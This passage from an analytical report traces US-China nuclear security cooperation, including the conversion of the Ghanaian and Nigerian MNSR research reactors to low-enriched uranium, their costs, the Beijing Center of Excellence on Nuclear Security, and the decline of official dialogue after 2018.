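A thief would have needed 25 such cores, and China built only nine. The simplest bomb design, the gun type that the United States used on Hiroshima, takes much more than 25 kg. Defense News suggests that terrorists could have added the Nigerian uranium to material stolen elsewhere or used it in a dirty bomb. The first danger is more serious because uranium is only weakly radioactive. Even a used core, which also contains fission products, would probably make a less harmful dirty bomb than a hospital's cobalt-60 source.

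The direct security gain from each conversion was therefore small. By December 2018, the NNSA had removed or confirmed the disposition of more than 6,725 kg of HEU and plutonium worldwide, according to World Nuclear News' *Nigeria becomes HEU free*. The two African cores made up about 0.03% of that. But their removal left Ghana and Nigeria with no known HEU to guard, however long their reactors ran.

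South Africa has a much larger stock and has not accepted American offers to remove it. In 2007 two armed teams broke into its Pelindaba nuclear site and spent nearly an hour inside the perimeter before escaping. The conversion program in Africa therefore dealt with small stocks whose owners were willing to give them up, but did not remove the most important one.

### The bargain of 2009–2010

For decades the United States concentrated on converting reactors that it or the Soviet Union had supplied, which generally used more HEU than Chinese-built ones. Chinese-built reactors got sustained attention later. In 2006 the IAEA brought their operators together to study whether the reactors could run on LEU.

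The two governments agreed at an industry meeting in Beijing in 2009 to work on converting the MNSRs, and they settled the terms over the following year. *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, by Miles Pomper and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress of the James Martin Center, describes those terms. The United States would pay $1.7 million and build a facility in China for testing new cores, while China would pay to convert the reactors it had supplied. The paper cites a 2013 book edited by the political scientist Alan Kuperman for this division of costs, and does not make clear whether the $1.7 million was the price of the facility or a separate payment.

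The laboratories signed their part of the deal on September 17, 2010. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne, China sign agreement to develop Zero Power Test Facility* (2010) does not state a sum, but reports that the agreement also covered making the first LEU core. The American contribution may therefore have gone beyond the building and its equipment.

Each side got something it could not easily have got alone. The United States had not supplied these reactors, so it lacked the design knowledge and a supplier's claim to the fuel. CIAE gained a new test facility and remained the supplier to its foreign customers.

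### Why the fuel could not simply be swapped

Nearly all of the uranium in LEU is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons without doing much to sustain the chain reaction. The old core contained 998 grams of uranium-235 at 90.2% enrichment, or about 1,107 grams of uranium in all. If CIAE had made identical fuel with 12.5% enriched uranium, the core would have contained only

1,107 g × 12.5% ≈ 138 g of uranium-235

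That is about a seventh of the original amount, far too little for a chain reaction. The core could not be enlarged either, because the new fuel had to fit in the existing reactor, which has places for 350 thin rods, or pins.

The engineers therefore chose a much denser fuel. The old pins contained an alloy of uranium and aluminum that was 27.5% uranium by weight. The new ones contain pellets of uranium dioxide, which are about three times as dense and 88% uranium. Odoi, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Conversion of International MNSR*, a design study by Ghanaian and American engineers, give figures for both cores. The uranium dioxide core would contain 1,358 grams of uranium-235:

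1,358 g ÷ 998 g ≈ 1.36, or 36% more uranium-235

(1,358 g ÷ 0.125) ÷ (998 g ÷ 0.902) ≈ 9.8 times as much uranium

Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress published the same ratios but applied them to Nigeria's reactor and misprinted one of the weights. A separate check using the densities also gives 9.8, the result of multiplying two ratios: the new fuel is 3.07 times as dense as the old and contains 3.2 times as much uranium by weight.

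The 2012 design was not the final one. With 348 pins it left only two places free, so the engineers raised the enrichment to 13% to be sure that the core would fit. Odoi, Gbadago and colleagues (2017), in *Conversion of the Ghana's Miniature Neutron Source Reactor from HEU to LEU*, report that the core tested in Beijing needed 334 pins. If each pin held as much uranium as in the earlier design, the totals hardly changed:

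| | Original core | 2012 design | Core tested in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 90.2% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Fuel pins | 344 | 348 | 334 |
| Uranium-235 | 998 g | 1,358 g | About 1,355 g |
| All uranium | 1,107 g | 10,860 g | About 10,430 g |

The number of pins had to be right because an MNSR depends on a narrow safety margin. Engineers use thousandths, or "mk," to measure how far a core exceeds the minimum for a chain reaction. An MNSR with new fuel should exceed that minimum by about 3.5 to 4 mk. With much less, the reactor could not run for long before it needed adjustment. At a little over 8 mk, the reaction could grow too fast for anyone to control.

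In the 2012 calculations, four extra pins added about 1 mk. The test in Beijing reached 4 mk with roughly four fewer pins than later calculations implied, so the calculations were off by about 1 mk, a quarter of the margin. The test facility let the engineers discover this before they shipped the core to Accra.

They also replaced the aluminum around the fuel with a zirconium alloy and thickened the cadmium in the control rod, which absorbs neutrons. The new core delivered fewer slow neutrons to the samples at the same power, so the 2012 study proposed raising its power to 34 kilowatts. Scientists could then expect to do the same research without weapons-usable fuel, much as some AI developers hope to remove dangerous capabilities from a model and keep the useful ones.

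The new core contains more uranium-235 than the old one, but nobody could use it in a bomb without enriching it further. A government with enrichment plants could do that, as Iran's could have before the 2025 strikes on its plants, so conversion protects better against theft than against misuse by a state.

### From the Beijing prototype to Ghana

CIAE converted its own reactor first. It removed the HEU in 2015, loaded the new core in March 2016 and reached full power on March 26, a few days before the last Nuclear Security Summit, where China announced the result. American engineers helped redesign the core and designed the container for the old core, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne, NNSA collaborate with China to convert micro-reactor*.

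Ghana had volunteered early, and in February 2011 a working group of MNSR operators chose its reactor to be the first converted outside China. Much of the next five years went into safety reviews, licenses and building work. *Efforts Made for the Conversion of Ghana's MNSR to LEU* (Odoi, Gbadago et al., 2014) describes how regulators from Ghana, China, Russia and the Czech Republic worked out who had to approve the transport. At the reactor, workers replaced the overhead crane, laid a concrete platform and resurfaced the road.

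The removal of the core began on August 19, 2016, and took ten days. Most of that time was rehearsal. Sosny, the Russian company that made the lifting equipment, set it up at a mock reactor, then trained and certified a Ghanaian team. On the eighth day, IAEA inspectors broke their seal on the real reactor, and Chinese specialists placed cadmium beside the core to keep the reactor from restarting. The control rod came out the next day. On the last day, the team lifted the whole core into a shielded cask and let the water drain for an hour.

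The cask spent 49 days under guard at a waste center in Accra. In October, specialists moved the core into a Czech shipping cask and put the cask inside a larger container designed to survive a plane crash. IAEA inspectors sealed both.

Ghana then had no working reactor for almost a year, and several doctoral students had to pause their research. The new core was tested in Beijing in the summer of 2016 but did not start up in Accra until July 2017. A CIAE team led by the physicist Li Yiguo raised the control rod two centimeters at a time until the chain reaction sustained itself. A journalist who watched the start-up described it in the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (2017), which says that the old core flew to Beijing on August 26. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International gives August 29.

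Ghana kept the mock reactor and turned it into a training center for operators from the other MNSR countries. Nigerian specialists had already observed the removal.

### Nigeria during the tariff war

When the team was ready to go to Nigeria in October 2018, the United States and China had imposed tariffs on a large share of each other's goods, and Washington had just restricted civil nuclear exports to China. The American, British, Norwegian and Chinese experts gathered in Ghana with Russian and Czech contractors. On October 20, the day they were due to leave, the governor of Kaduna state imposed a curfew after violence there killed dozens of people.

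American and Nigerian diplomats obtained an exemption two days later, on condition that the team finish within 24 hours. The removal in Ghana had taken ten days. Hours before the work began, President Trump told reporters that the United States would build up its nuclear arsenal and named China among the countries he meant to threaten.

A Russian cargo plane landed at 1:30 a.m. on October 23. After unloading, the team drove to the reactor under the protection of Nigerian soldiers and US State Department security staff, arriving at about 9 a.m. They removed the core that day and left the country. The fuel stayed in Nigeria under heavy guard for about six weeks while officials obtained permission to fly it over other countries.

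The new core arrived at the end of October and reached full power on November 27. The old one left Nigeria on December 4 and reached China two days later, as news broke that Canada had arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei at the request of the United States.

Wolfsthal was not surprised that the work had continued while the two governments argued. He said that countries that supply reactor fuel commonly take it back, and that the engineers had kept working well together. There was also little left to negotiate by then, because the design, the test facility and the equipment existed and the procedure had already worked in Ghana. The operation is good evidence that a prepared project can be finished when relations are bad, but weaker evidence that the two governments could have started one then.

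The United States also had to accept some uncertainty about the fuel. Peter Hanlon, the NNSA official in charge, acknowledged that Washington did not know what China would do with it. Wolfsthal guessed that China would reprocess it and that some might end up in China's military stockpile. China already had tons, so one or two more kilograms would make no practical difference.

### What the conversions cost

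On paper, China was to pay for the conversions. The figures published later are harder to fit together:

| Item | Reported cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the 2010 bargain | $1.7 million | United States |
| New core for Ghana | $1.5 million | Not stated |
| Whole project in Ghana | More than $20 million | Not broken down |
| Removing the old core from Nigeria | About $5.5 million | United States $4.3 million, Britain $900,000, Norway $290,000 |

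The figure of more than $20 million comes from a 2017 report in Nuclear Engineering International, apparently based on Xinhua. If removing Ghana's old core cost about as much as removing Nigeria's, the removal and the new core would account for only $7 million. Some of the rest probably paid for work needed because Ghana's conversion came first, including the new crane and platform, the mock reactor and changes to the shipping cask. The total may also include years of studies. This breakdown is inferred, however, and the true cost may have been lower.

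The reports are easier to reconcile if "conversion" in the original bargain meant designing, making and installing the new cores, and removing the old ones was a separate expense. Planning documents for Ghana support this reading, since the U.S. Department of Energy was to contract for the site work and the IAEA was to order the cask parts from Czech companies. In Nigeria, China contributed no money to the removal, according to Defense News, but the IAEA's *Nigeria Converts its Research Reactor from HEU to LEU Fuel* (2018) lists China among the project's supporters and reports that the new fuel was made and tested in China.

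The United States therefore paid much more than $1.7 million, since its share of the Nigerian removal alone was two and a half times that. China mainly contributed what money could not easily replace. It had designed the reactors, could make the new cores and was willing to take back the old ones. Without a country to accept the used fuel, the HEU would have stayed in Accra and Zaria.

The Nigerian removal cost $5.5 million for about 1 kg of HEU, which made it an expensive way to reduce the world's stock. But it cost far less than the $19.1 million the NNSA had spent on the port detectors at Yangshan, and its benefit didn't depend on anyone continuing to operate equipment.

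### The reactors still waiting

In 2017 the planners expected to convert the reactors in Iran and Pakistan after Nigeria's, and the one in Syria when conditions allowed. In June 2020, a year and a half after the Nigerian fuel reached China, the participants were still discussing which reactor to convert next.

Syria has since made more progress than the others. China had agreed to take back Syria's fuel before the civil war began in 2011, but the war stopped the work, and in 2021 it was still unclear whether any donor would pay for it. In June 2026, officials from Syria's new government spent a week at the IAEA in Vienna discussing conversion with technical teams from the United States, Canada and other countries, according to Syria's state news agency (Alzuhairi, 2026, *Syria discusses low-enriched fuel for MNSR reactor at IAEA talks in Vienna*). The report does not name China, which designed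 the reactor, among the participants.

Later that month the Syrian commission denied rumors that it was giving the reactor away. It said it would replace the HEU once the current fuel reached the end of its working life, according to Dhawa (2026), in *Syrian Atomic Energy Commission denies reports on transfer of research reactor*. It gave no date. The commission's head told the Qatar News Agency that LEU would be easier to obtain, because international restrictions had limited the supply of fuel. That gives Syria a practical reason to convert, apart from any concern about terrorism. (The reactor that the IAEA said in September 2026 had been configured to make material for nuclear weapons was a different one, which the Assad government was building in secret.)

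American willingness does not seem to be the main obstacle. In May 2026 the United States and Britain finished removing HEU from a closed reactor in Venezuela more than two years ahead of schedule, the UK Defence Journal reported. Transport may be harder to arrange for the MNSRs. The African removals relied on Sosny's equipment, and Western governments have been much less able to work with Russian companies since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

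Iran took part in the IAEA's technical meetings, but it is unclear whether it ever planned to convert its reactor. The 2015 nuclear deal left the reactor out, apparently because the negotiators did not consider it a priority. NTI's *Miniature Neutron Source Reactor (MNSR)* lists it as operating with 900 grams of 90% enriched uranium, but the page is no longer updated. The reactor's condition since the American and Israeli strikes on Iran is uncertain.

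The reactor is also a small part of a larger problem. In March 2026 the head of the IAEA said that just over 200 kg of uranium enriched to 60% was underground at Isfahan, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026). That uranium contains about 120 kg of uranium-235, or nearly five significant quantities. The reactor's core contains less than 1% as much uranium-235.

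Public information on the other two reactors is older. Pakistani officials said that in principle they supported reducing the use of HEU. Donors were thought to be ready to help, and China had confirmed that it would take the fuel. People interviewed by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies said that, as of 2021, the main delay was that Pakistan had not sent the IAEA a letter committing itself to the project. Pakistan also makes HEU for its own weapons, so giving up 1 kg at a research institute would do little to reduce the country's total.

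The operators of the Shenzhen reactor said they were willing to convert it but lacked the money. This delay is the hardest to explain, because the reactor is in one of China's richest cities, no foreign government has to agree, and Ghana's new core cost only $1.5 million. China had promised to pay for converting reactors it had supplied to other countries, but without an American partner or an approaching summit, nobody in Beijing seems to have treated the one in Shenzhen as urgent.

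## The Beijing Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security

The US and Chinese governments built the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security, in Beijing's Fangshan District, to train the Chinese guards, technicians and accountants responsible for nuclear material. Converting a reactor permanently removes its HEU, but most of China's nuclear material was going to stay where it was, in the care of these workers. The center was the largest nuclear project that both governments had funded directly, according to Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center starts operation* (2016).

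### From pledge to opening

American and Chinese specialists had been holding courses at a small facility since 2005. Dave Huizenga, a senior NNSA official, wanted a larger mock-up where trainees could practice tasks such as how a guard should respond to an alarm on the fence around a storage site. President Hu Jintao's pledge at the April 2010 summit gave the idea political backing.

Sources disagree about when the two sides signed the founding memorandum. A Sandia Labs press release gives 2010, while DefenceTalk's *Defense, Energy Experts Aid China's Nuclear Security* (2011), a reprinted US Defense Department article, gives January 19, 2011, during Hu's visit to Washington. The later date is almost certainly right, because the Defense Department article appeared within two weeks of the signing and both Chinese and American participants also give 2011. Sandia issued its press release five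 years later and probably confused the memorandum with the summit announcement. Thorpe, writing for NTI in 2026, names Presidents Obama and Hu as the signatories, but the signatories were the U.S. Department of Energy and CAEA.

The project then fell more than three years behind schedule. Huizenga had expected the center to be complete by 2012. But CAEA created the State Nuclear Security Technology Center (SNSTC), the body that would build and run it, only in November 2011, and the two sides agreed on financing only in April 2012. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz attended a groundbreaking ceremony on October 29, 2013, and construction began that December. According to Hecker, the center was completed in December 2015.

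Preparations had therefore taken almost three years and construction two. Once construction began, the deadline was the final Nuclear Security Summit. Peterson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the center was to be a "deliverable" for that meeting, and it opened on March 18, 2016, about two weeks before the leaders met in Washington.

### Who paid

Under the 2012 financing agreement, China paid for construction and operation, and the United States supplied specialized security equipment, according to *中美核安保示范中心概览* (Gu, Zhai and colleagues, 2016), an overview of the project by the center's staff. China presumably provided the land as well. *Nuclear training center on display* (Dong, 2016), an article in *China Daily*, reported that China provided 65% of the funding and the United States 35%.

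The amounts in dollars are less certain. An unnamed American official told The Washington Times (2013) that Washington would spend $10 million. If that was the whole American share, the total would have been

$10 million ÷ 0.35 ≈ $29 million

and China would have paid about $19 million. This is only a rough guide, because the official spoke more than two years before the opening and said the money was for a building, which does not fit the financing agreement.

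Even so, China clearly paid a much larger share than it had for the port detectors at Yangshan. It also covered the running costs, so the center did not need new American funding every year.

John Tkacik, a former State Department intelligence official, objected that China could afford to pay for the whole center. He saw little need for it unless it gave the United States some insight into China's nuclear materials and weapons complex. He was probably right about the money, but by paying part of the cost, the United States got a say in the center's design and in what it taught, which it could not have expected from a purely Chinese project. It got much less of the insight Tkacik wanted.

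### What the American laboratories supplied

Four US laboratories worked on the center under the NNSA's direction, with help from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. (Moniz told Dong that five laboratories were involved, so another may have had a smaller part.)

Sandia advised SNSTC on designing, operating and testing the security system at a mock nuclear plant. According to Pregenzer, the center's areas for testing equipment were also to be based largely on Sandia's own. Scientists at the U.S. Department of Energy's Oak Ridge laboratory helped set up the mock plant and the laboratories that analyze samples of nuclear material. Los Alamos and Pacific Northwest contributed equipment and expertise, though public accounts are less specific about their share. Specialists from both laboratories helped write the fullest joint account of the project, *An Overview of the Collaboration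 between the China Atomic Energy Authority and the NNSA* (Yaegle, Marlow and colleagues, 2016).

The center has 28,000 square meters of facilities on an eight-hectare campus. Gu and colleagues describe seven main parts:

| Facility | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical laboratory | Clean room, mass spectrometers, instruments that measure neutrons, gamma rays and heat | Measuring nuclear material |
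| Environmental laboratory | Equipment that simulates heat, humidity, vibration, rain, dust and electromagnetic interference | Testing whether security equipment works in harsh conditions |
| Outdoor test field | Microwave, infrared and vibration sensors, buried cables, cameras | Intrusion detection |
| Response force facility | Live-fire range and an area for tactical exercises | Training guards to stop an attack |
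| Mock storage vault | Sensors and barriers | Detecting and delaying thieves |
| Material accounting facility | Imitation of the processes in a fuel plant | Finding out whether material is missing |
| Emergency command center | Simulated thefts and terrorist attacks | Training managers to direct a response |

### How the courses work

Material accounting rests on a simple calculation. Suppose that a mock plant starts the month with 100 kg of uranium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. The trainees then measure everything left in containers and pipes, including residues, and find 89.4 kg:

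100 + 50 − 60 − 89.4 = 0.6 kg unaccounted for

Whether a gap of 0.6 kg suggests a theft depends on how accurately they can measure. The gap means little if their total could be wrong by 1 kg, but they have to investigate if it could be wrong by only 0.2 kg.

The center teaches two kinds of measurement. In nondestructive analysis, instruments measure an item's radiation or heat without opening it, which is quick but usually less precise. In destructive analysis, a chemist uses up a small sample, often by dissolving it and putting it through a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by mass. The NNSA donated instruments for both, along with certified reference materials, which are samples of precisely known composition that staff use to check the instruments. It made sense for the US to help here, because Zhang found Chinese accounting weakest at plants that handle nuclear material in bulk.

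Trainees learn the approach to intrusion detection and delay that the Americans brought to the Olympic sites. They can compare sensors on the outdoor field and see in the mock vault how long a barrier delays an intruder.

Guards at the center shoot laser pistols at moving human-shaped targets and climb over fences, according to Gaspar's article for the IAEA, *China's Nuclear Security Technology Centre supports international training efforts*. They also practice against mock attackers, which China did not require guards to do at working plants.

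Other courses cover smuggling interdiction and the security of transport and computers.

### Mock plants and real secrets

An outsider who helps protect a real plant learns where its sensors are, how long its guards take to arrive and which walls are weak. At a mock plant, American and Chinese engineers could work through the same problems without exposing any working site. The Chinese staff could then apply the methods elsewhere by themselves. (A joint center for testing AI systems could use stand-in models for the same reason.)

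The division of labor also limited what each side had to reveal. Yaegle and colleagues write that SNSTC was responsible for building, operating and maintaining the center and hired its own staff to develop and teach the courses. The NNSA provided equipment, helped develop the courses and supported the teaching during the first phase.

Each side had some access to the other's real sites. The Americans had evaluated security at two CIAE facilities in 2005, and Chinese technicians visited US facilities to see how the Americans guarded and tracked material. But the center's routine work did not depend on such visits, so it could continue if either government stopped them.

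The donated equipment was harder to separate from military uses. A mass spectrometer that helps detect missing uranium can also help a weapons program analyze its material, so governments control exports of the most capable instruments. It is unclear whether the United States kept any right to check how China used the donated spectrometers. The added risk was probably small, since China had been making nuclear weapons for half a century and already had laboratories for that work.

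### How many people the center has trained

When the center opened, CAEA's chairman said it could train about 2,000 people a year. Actual attendance was well below that. Gaspar reported in early 2020 that more than 3,000 people, including 800 from abroad, had completed courses since the opening nearly four years earlier:

3,000 ÷ 3.9 years ≈ 770 a year, or about 38% of capacity

*SNSTC/COE's Practice on Human Resource Development in the Field of Nuclear Security* (Chen and Liu, 2020), written by two members of the center's staff, also gives a total of more than 3,000 trainees, from hundreds of courses and workshops. Its figures on Chinese power plants date from March 2019. If the training total does too, the center trained an average of about 1,000 people a year, half its capacity.

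A slow start is unsurprising, since Oak Ridge and SNSTC were still developing courses together in 2017 and a new center needs time to find instructors and students. The pandemic kept most foreigners out of China from 2020 until early 2023, so the number of foreign trainees probably fell sharply.

Neither account breaks the total down by year or by country. Most of the center's trainees were Chinese, but about 27% came from other countries, which both governments had intended the center to serve.

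*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, counts more than 6,000 attendances from abroad at Chinese training sessions. This newer, larger figure is not an update of the earlier one, because it covers all of China's international cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy. It also presumably counts a person who came twice as two attendances.

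### From attendance to security

Even complete attendance figures would show only that people took the courses. Training makes a plant safer from theft only if trainees learn something useful, their managers let them apply it, and the new practices last. A guard may do well in exercises at the center and then return to a plant where colleagues switch off the exit detectors, as guards at enrichment plants had reportedly done.

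Outsiders can see little of this. Plants rarely publish the results of their security tests because a thief could use them. An absence of known thefts is also weak evidence of good security, because few people may have tried and a government might conceal a successful theft. A count of trainees therefore has the same weakness as the NNSA's count of equipped ports.

The best public evidence comes from outside reviews. In July 2026, an IAEA team finished a 12-day follow-up to its earlier review of how China protects nuclear material and facilities. In *国际原子能机构高度肯定我国核安保体系*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Gu (2026) writes that the team agreed China's national system had improved in all areas and found several practices worth recommending to other countries. For the first time, the review covered the protection of a small modular reactor, a compact design that companies can build largely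 in factories.

This is better evidence than attendance, because international specialists made the judgment. But the published summary came through CAEA, which had an interest in a favorable account, and such reviews take place at a government's invitation. The result also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the center, since China passed new laws and spent heavily on equipment during the same decade.

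### The argument over military sites

The center opened without the formal participation of the laboratories and facilities that hold most of China's weapons-usable material and all of its nuclear weapons. That month Zhang called the military sector the area "that arguably matters most." Since the laboratory program ended in 1999, he wrote, the two governments had not even discussed working directly to secure China's military material. He wanted them to restart the program and exchange visits to military sites, beginning with less sensitive ones.

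American officials had hoped to reach those sites indirectly. Huizenga said in 2011 that if good practices spread through the civilian sector, "the defense people will benefit from it indirectly." Critics quoted in the Washington Times also expected this, but objected that American equipment and training would then support China's growing arsenal. A White House spokeswoman replied that the center would not be involved in securing Chinese weapons.

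The critics' objection is weaker than it sounds, because better guards and inventories do not make warheads more powerful, and a stolen Chinese weapon would endanger Americans too. The objection applies better to the laboratory instruments, which have uses beyond security.

The center's work could plausibly have reached the military. CAEA regulates both the civilian and military sectors, and SNSTC belongs to the administration that oversees China's defense industry. Zhang had heard that individuals from some nuclear institutions joined workshops with the Americans. Pregenzer pointed out that the same security principles apply to military material and that the center's facilities would be "broadly applicable" to it.

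Hecker is the most optimistic about the result. He believes that cooperation since the 1980s "greatly enhanced" security at all Chinese nuclear sites, and that CAEP's facilities benefited through CIAE. He concedes, though, that the Americans cannot tell how much the military adopted.

Zhang had anticipated this kind of argument before the center opened. In *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security*, he described the center as a way to strengthen security in China and throughout Asia, but warned that indirect benefits to the military would be limited as long as nobody knew what problems military sites had. A general course on accounting might help a military storekeeper, for example, but the instructors could not correct a weakness they had never heard about.

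Some good practices probably spread, because the methods are general and the civilian and military sectors answer to the same authorities. Hecker's claim about all Chinese sites goes beyond the evidence. The United States had no way to check it, and the center could not provide one because its design kept Americans away from sensitive places.

### The center today

SNSTC still runs the center and also provides technical support for China's controls on nuclear material and on nuclear imports and exports. In September 2019, SNSTC became an IAEA Collaborating Centre, a partner institution for research and training. In that role, it works with the IAEA to improve radiation detectors and physical protection systems, partly by testing them in simulated harsh conditions. It has also built training partnerships with South Korea, Russia and the European Union.

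The American role has shrunk far more than the two governments expected. In September 2015 they signed a statement of intent to cooperate more closely on nuclear security, nonproliferation and counterterrorism. At the 2016 summit, Moniz predicted that the US laboratories would keep working with the center on training and technology. But China owned the buildings, employed the staff and paid the running costs, so the center could stay open without the laboratories. In July 2026, American specialists met Chinese counterparts there for an unofficial dialogue that NTI organized with SNSTC and a Chinese arms control association.

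## The decline of official cooperation after 2018

Neither the United States nor China ever announced an end to their joint work against nuclear terrorism. The last known session of their annual dialogue on nuclear security took place in April 2018, and the remaining official contacts dwindled over the next several years. Washington also restricted civil nuclear trade with China, and in 2024 China suspended talks on arms control. These were separate developments, with different causes:

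| Subject | What happened | When | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | The annual dialogue lapsed | After April 2018 | No announced decision, but by 2022 the United States was more reluctant to resume |
| Civil nuclear trade | Export limits, then restrictions on one large Chinese company | 2018–2021 | United States |
| Arms control | Talks stopped after a single meeting in November 2023 | 2024 | China |

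### The annual dialogue

Presidents Obama and Xi announced the dialogue in 2015, during Xi's state visit to the United States. Officials first met in Stockholm on February 20, 2016. In a joint statement at the last Nuclear Security Summit, published by the White House (2016), the two governments said they planned to meet every year.

The dialogue continued under Donald Trump, with a second session in Washington in May 2017, four months after he became president. The American delegation included the FBI and the Pentagon as well as the NNSA, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2017).

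The third session was held in Beijing on April 17, 2018. Officials from both countries praised existing projects and agreed to do more on reactor conversion, radioactive sources and radiation detection, and to make full use of the Beijing training center. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Third China-United States Nuclear Security Dialogue* (2018) does not suggest that either side expected this meeting to be the last.

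A second official channel, on nuclear smuggling, had opened in Beijing in October 2016. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Counter Nuclear Smuggling Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2016) describes the first meeting, but it is unclear how long the channel lasted.

Miles Pomper and Sanjana Gogna, in their chapter of Santoro's 2022 collection, say in one place that the annual dialogue stopped in 2018 and in another that it had not met since 2019. The later date may refer to a different meeting, in July 2019, between Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, and Fu Cong, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department. They discussed nonproliferation, according to the ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2019), which does not mention the many agencies that attended the annual dialogue.

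Nobody has said publicly why there was no fourth session. The pandemic cannot explain it, because a session was due in 2019 and travel did not stop until 2020.

The reasons the dialogue did not restart are better documented. Pomper and Gogna found that China was keen to resume it while American officials hesitated. One person involved in nuclear diplomacy told them that US policy toward China mixed confrontation, competition and cooperation, and that "it is not clear where nuclear security fits in." Officials had also moved to other jobs, and the US government had turned to other subjects. China risked little by expressing interest in talks that the Americans were avoiding, but some of the work it wanted was specific, such as training nuclear power plant operators to cope with a crisis like the pandemic.

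Cooperation among technical staff lasted longer. Two years after the Beijing session, Robert Einhorn, the former State Department official whose 1994 letter had authorized the laboratory exchanges, wrote in *Revitalizing Nonproliferation Cooperation With Russia and China* (Einhorn, 2020) that some working-level contacts had survived, but that the senior officials who used to steer them no longer met.

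In 2022 the NNSA told Pomper and Gogna that it had worked with China's environment ministry to train inspectors of strong radioactive sources. The two sides were also discussing electron-beam machines, which can do some of the work of industrial irradiators but contain no cobalt-60 that could be stolen. But American involvement at the Beijing center seemed to have gradually stopped.

### Restrictions on nuclear trade

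The trade restrictions came from a fear, older than the Trump administration, that China's government would put American reactor technology to military use. When Obama sent the new trade agreement to Congress in 2015, an official assessment warned that the unusual sealed pumps in the AP1000, a power reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse, might be useful in Chinese naval reactors. A 2007 agreement had transferred the AP1000's technology to China.

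After a review led by the National Security Council, the Trump administration tightened its policy on nuclear exports to China in October 2018. In August 2019 the Commerce Department put China General Nuclear, a large state-owned power company, and three of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, which means American firms generally need a license to supply them. The department alleged that the companies had sought, or helped others seek, advanced American nuclear technology and material for the Chinese military. Pomper and Gogna report that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped American trade in radioactive materials with China General Nuclear in November 2021.

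These measures did not target work on guards, detectors or reactor conversion. American and Chinese specialists removed the HEU from Nigeria's reactor in the weeks after the October 2018 policy took effect, which is good evidence that the two governments could still separate nuclear security from trade.

They could not separate the two completely. Export control was among the first subjects of the laboratory workshops in the 1990s, and the 2004 statement of intent also covered it. By 2022 the once robust bilateral dialogue on export control had become limited. China passed its own Export Control Law in October 2020, which many observers saw as a response to American restrictions, and sought support at the United Nations for opposing those restrictions. The two countries, whose officials had once taught each other how to keep sensitive goods from smugglers, were now using export controls against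 each other's companies.

### The arms control talks

On November 6, 2023, Sun Xiaobo of the Chinese Foreign Ministry and Mallory Stewart of the State Department met in Washington to discuss arms control. Nuclear security was one of many items on the agenda, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023). Officials were therefore still discussing the subject five years after the dialogue dedicated to it had lapsed.

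*China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reported in June 2024 that China had given no substantive reply to three American proposals for reducing nuclear risks and had declined to schedule another meeting. China suspended the talks that year, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

The United States wanted to talk about arms control and China refused, the reverse of their positions on nuclear security two years earlier. China had more to lose from arms control than from nuclear security cooperation, which would not have required it to give up any weapons. Hecker puts China's arsenal at perhaps 600 warheads, compared with about 5,200 for the United States, and Chinese officials argue that the country with the smaller arsenal should not have to accept limits first.

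Arms control has since had a modest revival. In 2026 American and Chinese officials met quietly to discuss US allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that they set out no steps toward either aim, and *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reports no immediate breakthrough. The dialogue could eventually cover theft and smuggling, but officials have not announced plans for this.

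### Whether Congress blocked the work

Congress cut off money for similar work in Russia after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The 2015 defense authorization law ended the Pentagon's threat reduction program there after fiscal year 2015 unless Congress passed a new law to allow it. Roll Call (2015) reported that Congress also provided none of the $92.3 million the Energy Department had requested for its own projects in Russia, though it left some unspent money untouched.

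The defense law for fiscal 2018 later made the ban more explicit. It barred the Energy Department from spending nuclear security money on contracts with Russia or assistance to it unless the Secretary of Energy certified an urgent nuclear threat there and the Secretaries of State and Defense agreed.

There is no sign of an equivalent ban for China. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Major FMWG-Related Provisions* (2017), a summary of the nuclear security provisions in the 2018 law, lists the restriction on Russia but none on China. The summary covers only one year's law, so it cannot rule out a restriction in another year. But when Einhorn compared the two countries in 2020, he mentioned a congressional ban only for Russia and noted that the legal framework for working with China was still in place. He therefore thought cooperation with China might be easier to revive.

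If Congress never imposed a ban, American officials could have resumed much of the work without a new law, but they would have had to defend it to a Congress increasingly hostile to contact with Chinese laboratories.

### Three explanations for the lapse

A lack of American money may explain the decline in work at the ports, where the NNSA stopped planning new sites after the Obama administration proposed deep budget cuts in 2012, but it does not explain the decline in the rest of the program. The 2018 defense law provided $125.5 million for converting reactors from HEU, $166.3 million for securing radioactive sources and $139.4 million for detecting smuggling, the three subjects on which officials in Beijing agreed to do more that April. These were worldwide budgets, but projects in China were inexpensive by comparison. The American share of removing Nigeria's fuel was $4.3 million, China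 paid to run the Beijing center, and an annual meeting of officials cost very little.

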